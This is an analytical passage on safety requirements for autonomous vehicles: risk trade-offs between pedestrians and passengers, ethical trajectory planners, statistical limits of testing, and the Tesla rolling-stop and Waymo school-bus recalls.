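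Supporters of this test also worry about delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, the early policy could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes their finding that this policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they examined, and in the long term under all of them.

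Kalra argues that regulators should not wait for flawless driverless cars, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Mark Rosekind, who then headed NHTSA, told a symposium in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. If driverless cars that were 10% safer had replaced every human driver, about 3,500 of those people would have lived.

Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure a 10% improvement in fatality rates during the first years of deployment, and that today's road users bear the harm if the technology fails to improve as promised. They also doubt that the public will accept a 10% improvement. In a study they cite, people would tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

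Both A and B are far more than 10% safer than human drivers, so the argument for early release gives no reason to prefer A to B. That argument conflicts with the limit on pedestrian deaths only if A is ready and B is not.

A company can state its release policy without saying how risk is distributed. Waymo (2020) wrote that it would reduce traffic injuries and fatalities by driving safely and responsibly, and would move into new environments when its safety methods supported a finding that it was ready. Design A would fulfil the first promise. *Risk Management Core* (2023) lists deaths per year, severe accidents per year and a positive risk balance among the forms that numerical criteria take, and says a system's remaining risk is hard to compare with them. As stated, none of the three distinguishes pedestrians from passengers.

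### Planners that spread risk between road users

A limit on pedestrian deaths applies to a whole fleet, but the deaths result from individual manoeuvres. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room by moving further into the oncoming lane, which is safer for the cyclist but more dangerous for the car's passengers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that accounts for both effects.

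The planner generates many possible paths. For each path it estimates the probability p that each road user will be in a collision, and the harm H that the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The road user's risk is the highest value of p·H at any moment along the path. Harm depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

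Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two road users. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 47 km/h and the car's by 3 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash data to convert such changes into harm, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people outside them. They left out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

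The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses only from the best level available. A path whose risk exceeds the acceptable maximum falls below the top level, so the car stays behind the cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner still picks one, but based only on risk, not on comfort or progress. The maximum is therefore a constraint with a fallback, like those in the previous section.

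Within a level, the planner scores the risk of each path with a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Average risk to all road users | Reduce the overall risk |
| J_E | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Treat people equally |
| J_M | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Protect the worst-off |
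| J_R | Risk to people partly responsible for the danger, such as those breaking traffic rules | Give their risk less weight |

Geisslinger and colleagues intend the last term, J_R, to reduce the weight of a responsible person's risk without making the planner favor paths that endanger them for no benefit. Their printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because it omits the division by the number of road users that J_B includes. With four road users and a responsibility of 0.5, J_B adds a quarter of that person's risk and J_R subtracts half of it, so a path more dangerous to that person would score better. Dividing J_R by four would solve the problem.

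The equality term has a more interesting weakness. Suppose the car can overtake the cyclist in three ways, with these invented risks in millionths:

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Leaves more room | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Moves far into the oncoming lane | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

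If the other terms are ignored, the planner picks the last path. That doubles the passenger's risk compared with the middle path without reducing the cyclist's, which philosophers call levelling down. Halving the weight on equality makes the last two paths score the same, and any lower weight favours the middle one. Engineers could instead drop the equality term and limit the cyclist's risk to 4. That excludes the close pass, so the planner picks the middle path because its average risk is lower.

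Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting its principles equally. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which accounted for only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The other road users did not react to the car, so the test left out responsibility. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the accidents that occurred, harm to others was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in their risk model and the small number of accidents.

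They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide. The planner compares paths with one another, not with human driving, so it cannot by itself ensure that no group is worse off than before.

A more recent planner also accounts for how predictable the car is to others. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the earlier work for estimating every risk from the automated car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may calculate that it has plenty of room, but the other driver does not know this. Their planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move and counts greater uncertainty as greater risk.

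They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 were based on recordings from an American highway. An "egoistic" version minimised the risk to the car, an "altruistic" one minimised the risk to everyone else, and a "collective" one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. It barely reduced the car's progress, which averaged about 52 metres at the T-junctions under either version. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk, because it endangered the car without consistently making others much safer.

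These figures come from the planner's own measure of risk, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. The collective version still minimises an average, so it could raise one group's risk whenever others gained more. Tolksdorf and colleagues show that a car can make others safer with a modest loss to itself, which suggests that a limit on pedestrians' risk need not cause a large loss. But they compare the car with an egoistic robot, and recommendation 1 requires a comparison with human drivers.

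### Whether the limit costs lives

In the invented city, the limit certainly leads to ten extra deaths a year, and someone who wants to minimise deaths will ask what could justify them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick offers one answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished the goal of minimising rights violations from a side constraint, which limits what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. The goal could justify framing an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people, but a side constraint against violating rights would forbid it. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives, and a benefit to others does not compensate the person harmed to produce it. On this view, the company may not release A, because the safety of its passengers does not compensate the extra pedestrians it kills.

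Nozick's argument fits this case imperfectly. Design A does not use pedestrians as a means, and Design B still kills 18 of them. A strict side constraint against exposing people to a risk of death would ban driving, and Nozick thought that risk posed serious problems for a theory of rights. The rule "No group worse off than before" avoids that ban by using human driving as the baseline. It keeps the structure of a side constraint but protects groups, while Nozick's argument concerns individuals.

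That difference matters because most people belong to both groups. Suppose the city has a million people, and each person's risk is proportional to how much they walk and ride. Their chances of dying in a year, in millionths, are then:

| Person | Human driving | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides and walks an average amount | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Rides half the average and walks twice the average | 80 | 85 | 57 |
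| Never rides and walks an average amount | 20 | 40 | 18 |

The average resident is safer under A and could reasonably resent a rule that forbids it, but someone who never rides is twice as likely to die under A as under human driving and gets nothing in return. The case for the limit is therefore strongest where some people mostly walk because they are too young or too poor to ride, and weakest where almost everyone walks and rides a similar amount.

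The stronger reply from critics of side constraints is that forbidding a harm can permit more of it. Suppose the only available design would raise pedestrian deaths from 20 a year to 22 in its first year, after which engineers could use what they learned on the road to cut them to 10 a year. Over five years, releasing it would lead to 62 pedestrian deaths and refusing it to 100, so a limit meant to protect pedestrians would lead to 38 more of their deaths.

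Nozick could answer that the company is responsible for what its own cars do, but not for what human drivers do. This answer works better for a company than for a regulator, who is responsible for road safety as a whole. The regulator could apply the limit to the five-year total, which would allow the design. But the fall to 10 is a forecast, and Koopman and Widen have good reason to distrust promises of future safety from companies that want to sell cars today.

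The limit can lead to many more deaths if it delays deployment. If A is ready now and B needs two more years, keeping A off the road until then means 50 more deaths a year, or 100 in total. Instead of banning A entirely, the city could allow it on motorways, where few people walk, and keep it out of the centre.

The limit also ignores how far a design exceeds it. A design that killed 10 people in cars and 21 on foot would cause only 31 deaths, but it would fail because of one extra pedestrian death. Choosing B instead would mean 32 more deaths in cars and three fewer on foot, which is very hard to defend. A small tolerance, say 10% above the old figure, would admit this design and still exclude A. Whoever set the tolerance would be deciding how many extra pedestrian deaths to accept for a lower total, which is the kind of trade the limit was supposed to prevent, but a rule that treated one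 extra death the same as 20 would be strange.

### Measuring risk in small groups

A limit also has to be measurable. Koopman and Widen put the American road death rate at about one per 74 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without killing anyone before anyone could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. When they wrote, robotaxi companies each claimed between one and three million miles.

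The distance needed for a group is inversely proportional to its share of deaths. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. For a group that accounts for one death in a hundred, it would need 22 billion miles without a death in that group. A major software update may make the earlier miles poor evidence about the current version.

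Large transfers of risk are easier to detect than small ones. In the invented city, 40 pedestrian deaths under design A would be obvious within a year. Under B, the long-run average is 18 deaths a year, but chance alone would push the count above 20 in about one year in four, and distinguishing B reliably from human driving would take more than a decade. A regulator could therefore detect that A breaks the limit long before the company could prove that B complies.

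Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Koopman and Widen list ten that might need protection, including people with darker skin and people with sensory impairments. If a regulator ran an independent test on each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet that had harmed none of them would still fail at least one test about 40% of the time. Stricter tests would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real transfers of risk.

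Crash records are often too poor to identify the groups. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that many crashes go unrecorded, and that records may not give the exact circumstances or make clear whether the automation was on. They think conclusive statistics on injuries and deaths could take decades.

The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the limit itself. Hardly any design could meet the standard for the smallest groups if a company had to prove before release that no group would be worse off. But if a regulator had to prove harm afterwards, a fleet could endanger wheelchair users for years before there were enough deaths to prove it.

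## Showing that the requirement is met, before and after release

The duty to stop at a stop sign is easier to check than a limit on the risk to a small group, because each crossing either complies or doesn't, and a tester can tell which without anyone getting hurt. The evidence the company needs still depends on how its engineers framed the requirement. If they treated rolling through as a hazard, they must argue that the remaining risk of injury is acceptable and that they worked as rigorously as the integrity level demands. If they treated stopping as a constraint, they must show that the car never rolls through, or does so below a stated rate, and that they excluded every design that rolls through from the product.

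### The stop sign in a safety case

A safety case divides a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the stop sign, the two versions might look like this:

| | Hazard form | Constraint form |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk that the car hits someone at a stop sign is acceptable | The car stops at stop signs before entering the junction |
| Was the analysis right? | A hazard table with a reason for each rating | A lawyer's review of what counts as stopping, and of each exception |
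| Did the engineers build it properly? | Reviews, fault tests and other records that ASIL C requires | A proof or code review showing that the planner never chooses to roll, and a record of rejected designs |
| Does it work on the road? | Tests and simulations that put the risk below 1 in 100 million per crossing | Tests that put missed signs below 1 in 1,000, sorted by how visible the sign is |
| What would refute the claim? | The car overlooks people more often than estimated | One deliberate roll, or too many missed signs |

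A car that rolls through an empty junction refutes nothing in the hazard column.

Requirements in the constraint column need both a proof and tests. Engineers may be able to prove that, for every possible input, the planner discards every path that crosses the line before the car has stopped. But the proof only covers signs the software has recognised, so the engineers also have to measure how often it recognises signs.

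The record of rejected designs matters because an auditor can't see them by inspecting the finished car. Suppose one team drops rolling stops because the law forbids them, and another because the feature is unreliable. Their cars behave the same way at release, but the second team may bring the feature back once it works. A dated entry that names the rejected design and the rule it broke gives auditors evidence to check and later engineers a reason to leave the feature out.

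No standard requires a company to write the constraint column in this form. The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which a standards shop still lists as the most recent, covers the processes for "building and evaluating a safety argument". UL lists metrics and the product's life cycle among its topics. According to the scope text in the GlobalSpec catalogue, the requirements are necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to the standard's lists of things to consider. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask why a safety case omits traffic law, but the company still writes the claim.

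ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of cars that drive themselves under at least some conditions. It covers design, testing and what the company does after release. The guidance on what happens after release adds to ISO 26262, whose safety case, as Koopman and Widen describe it, rests on evidence from development. They observe that car makers presume a vehicle is safe once series production starts. The guidance may soon change, since ISO had started a new project for the same document by 1 December 2025.

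### What 3,000 clean stops prove

Suppose a car stops correctly at 3,000 stop signs in a row. If its true breach rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To get a limit with 95% confidence, engineers look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A car with a breach rate above about 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 95% or more of runs of 3,000 trials. When n is large, n trials without a breach put the 95% upper limit on the breach rate at roughly 3/n. A single breach raises that limit to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

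Even if testing shows that violations occur in no more than 1 in 1,000 stops, a fleet that makes a million stops a day could break the law 1,000 times a day. Three million test stops without a violation would lower that limit to one a day.

The hazard column is much harder to test directly. The car would need to make about 300 million crossings without hitting anyone to show that the risk is below 1 in 100 million per crossing. Engineers instead estimate the probability of each event that leads to a collision and multiply the estimates. If someone is in the car's path at 1 crossing in 100, the car overlooks 1 such person in 10,000, and 1 in 100 of the people it overlooks fails to get clear, the risk is 1 in 100 million per crossing. Engineers can test each estimate separately, but the product may be wrong if the same cause affects several of them. In fog, for example, the car overlooks more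 people, and fewer of them notice the car in time to get clear.

Both kinds of test reveal little about rare situations. Suppose branches cover most of one stop sign in 1,000, and the car drives through half of those without stopping. It then breaches the requirement at 1 crossing in 2,000, and a test of 3,000 random crossings would have a 22% chance of finding no breaches. Such a test would include about three covered signs. If the car stopped correctly at all three, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 63% of covered signs.

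The trials may not be independent either. If testers drive past the same 100 signs 30 times each, and the car's success depends mainly on the sign, they have tested closer to 100 cases than 3,000, and the limit is about 3%.

Testers can look for covered signs, or build them in a simulator, and test the software on 3,000 of them. This works for situations that somebody has thought of, provided that simulated branches affect the software as real ones do. It works less well for sudden changes that affect many cars at once, such as Koopman and Widen's examples of a power cut that affects traffic signals, an overloaded phone network and a faulty software update. Because every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, hundreds of cars could make the same mistake at about the same time.

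### Tesla's rolling stops

Before its 2022 recall, Tesla had built a feature that followed the hazard form closely. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), cars with a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions held:

1. The feature was enabled in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
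3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Most of the conditions reduce the chance or severity of a collision, and none concerns whether the law permits the roll.

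Tesla released the rolling-stop feature in October 2020. It met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 vehicles. The company knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to rolling stops. But its report doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars made, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the feature was safe. Had the cars made 30,000 rolling stops without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate would be one in 10,000, which no safety team would accept.

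The remedy resembles a constraint, because Tesla disabled the feature when it could have lowered the speed or added an eighth condition. But Tesla and NHTSA (2022) both justified the remedy by risk, saying that failing to stop can make a crash more likely. NHTSA had good reason to put it that way. Koopman and Widen explain that the agency acts against breaches of federal vehicle standards and against defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and a state's traffic law is not a federal vehicle standard. They add that NHTSA looks for specific dangerous behaviour and has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall.

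In its report, Tesla calls the decision voluntary, so the case doesn't show that NHTSA would have ordered a recall, or that it would reject rolling stops by a car with far better sensors. The report also doesn't describe how the planner represented the rule. The seven conditions look like exceptions to a hard constraint, but they could equally have switched off a penalty. After the recall, the planner might discard every rolling path or only penalize it heavily.

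### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a stronger claim to overall safety. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report, although there had been no crash. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency called the problem "traffic safety violations" and judged that earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

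Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes its cars' failure to keep waiting for stopped school buses to a conflict between two requirements. The software was designed to wait for a stopped school bus, but also to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted the actions of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked the failure to 12 citations and no collisions.

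Waymo defended itself mainly by treating the requirement as a hazard. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes its chief safety officer as saying that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. According to the recall report, the sensors for detecting people still worked fully while the cars passed buses. Waymo also believed that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

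In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo when its cars may pass a stopped school bus, whether it believed its approach complied with each applicable traffic law, and how it monitored compliance. NHTSA justified these questions by saying that breaking school bus laws may increase the risk of a crash. It therefore treated a breach without injury as enough to start an investigation, as one would with a constraint, but explained its concern in terms of a hazard.

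There was a similar response in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA said it would examine how the car was meant to behave near schools, including whether it kept to speed limits.

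### Violations after the fix

Bus cameras in the Austin, Texas, school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the district's lawyer's complaint that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo mentioned software updates. Those five are limited evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may not have had it yet.

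Later incidents are harder to dismiss. A district official cited one on 1 December in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Blad reports that by late January the count had reached 23 in Austin, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo had also brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven buses from different makers, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

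Tests can miss rare violations. In Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), Waymo says its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If they had 3,000 a week the previous autumn, the 12 citations over about seven weeks would amount to one per 1,750 encounters. The real violation rate would be higher if some violations led to no citation. At one per 1,750, a test of 3,000 encounters would have found no violations 18% of the time. A hundred correct stops in an afternoon would only have shown that the violation rate was below about 3%.

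One later violation had a different cause, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo may well be right that human drivers do worse.

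On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry has not reached a conclusion. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential in the filing, so outsiders cannot calculate the breach rate before and after the fix.

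Different authorities applied different kinds of requirement to the same behaviour. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, puts Austin's tickets at $300 each. A ticket is a penalty in the optimisation sense, and 19 of them would cost $5,700, which a large company could treat as a minor expense. A recall is closer to a constraint, because the company has to correct the behaviour and cannot pay to continue it. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it will still have to decide whether "adequate" means no violations or just fewer than human drivers commit.

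This case reveals even less about Waymo's planner than the Tesla case did about Tesla's. According to the recall report, the corrected software does not "prioritize" getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The old software could have weighed two penalties, ranked the duty to keep out of the way above the duty to wait, or had a hard constraint to wait with an exception for blocking a priority vehicle. Any of these designs would have sent the car past the bus. In the January incident, a planner whose rule allowed no exceptions would also have passed the bus, because it had received the wrong answer.

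### Which breaches to log and when to act

A company that wants to detect breaches after release needs to log the ones that hurt nobody. For each stop line its cars cross without stopping, it should record whether the software had recognised the sign, which version was running, and whether a remote assistant took part. It also needs to record how many stop signs the cars encountered, because 12 breaches could be a tiny or a large fraction of that total. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for much the same information, including how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

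The car's own log will omit some of the most important cases, because software that misses a stop sign records an ordinary crossing. In the January incident, the log might well show a car lawfully passing a bus with no active signals. The company therefore needs evidence from outside the software, such as bus cameras, police citations, maps of known signs, and people who review a sample of the video without seeing what the software detected. Internal monitoring is still useful. Waymo's monitoring found the first event that the company later traced to the August release, even though that event had not led to a citation.

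Under the constraint form, if a car recognises a stop sign and deliberately rolls through it, that one case should be enough to trigger a fix, because it proves that the planner permits something the company promised to exclude. If the car fails to detect a sign or a school bus, the company should count how often this happens. Suppose it tolerates one missed school bus in 10,000 and its cars meet 3,000 a week. It should expect about one miss every three weeks. At that rate, three or more misses in a single week would happen by chance about once in five years, so the company should investigate immediately, even if no child was near. Under the hazard form, the same three misses matter only as far as they raise the estimated risk of injury.

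Waymo took 38 days from that first event to decide on the fix, and another 18 to install it in every car. Its Safety Board then looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall. That comparison helps estimate the risk, but a company that had adopted the constraint would not need the comparison to decide whether to act.

A company can also keep its cars away from a situation until they can handle it. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to stop. In 2026 it was more willing to restrict its service because of other problems. It limited freeway driving because of trouble with construction zones and began to lift the limits only after it had started updating the software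 (Waymo, 2026). It also tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into floodwater, before it had a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

Waymo may have thought those problems were more likely to cause a crash. Under a constraint, the company would have to keep its cars away from school buses until they obeyed the law, regardless of how likely a crash was. A defender of Waymo could reply that its passengers would then travel with human drivers, who might pass more buses. People make the same objection to limits on pedestrian deaths, and it is just as hard to dismiss here if Waymo's figures are right.

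### When an update reopens a settled rule

According to the recall report, Waymo's cars were designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles before August 2025, and this behaviour had not caused the problem. The problem appeared when engineers changed the predictions that the behaviour depended on. A team that retested only the parts it had changed could easily have missed the effect on school buses. Developers therefore need to test a constraint on every release, whatever the release was meant to change.

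After an update, the 3,000 clean stops count as evidence for the new version only if engineers can show that the changes could not affect stopping. Engineers will rarely be able to show this for learned software, because a small amount of retraining can alter its behaviour in unexpected places. Repeating the 3,000 encounters for each release is practical in a simulator but usually not on the road, so the evidence for a new version will rely more on simulation than the evidence for the first version did.

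Software updates can correct a fault throughout a fleet much faster than anyone could retrain human drivers. They are also necessary, because a ticket doesn't change how the cars drive. Pickford, an Austin school official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". But a bad update spreads just as fast, which is a reason to install new software in a few cars first and compare their breaches with those of the rest. If the update fixes a breach, the cars that don't yet have it will go on breaking the law. The company can prevent this by keeping those cars off the routes where the breach occurs until they are updated.
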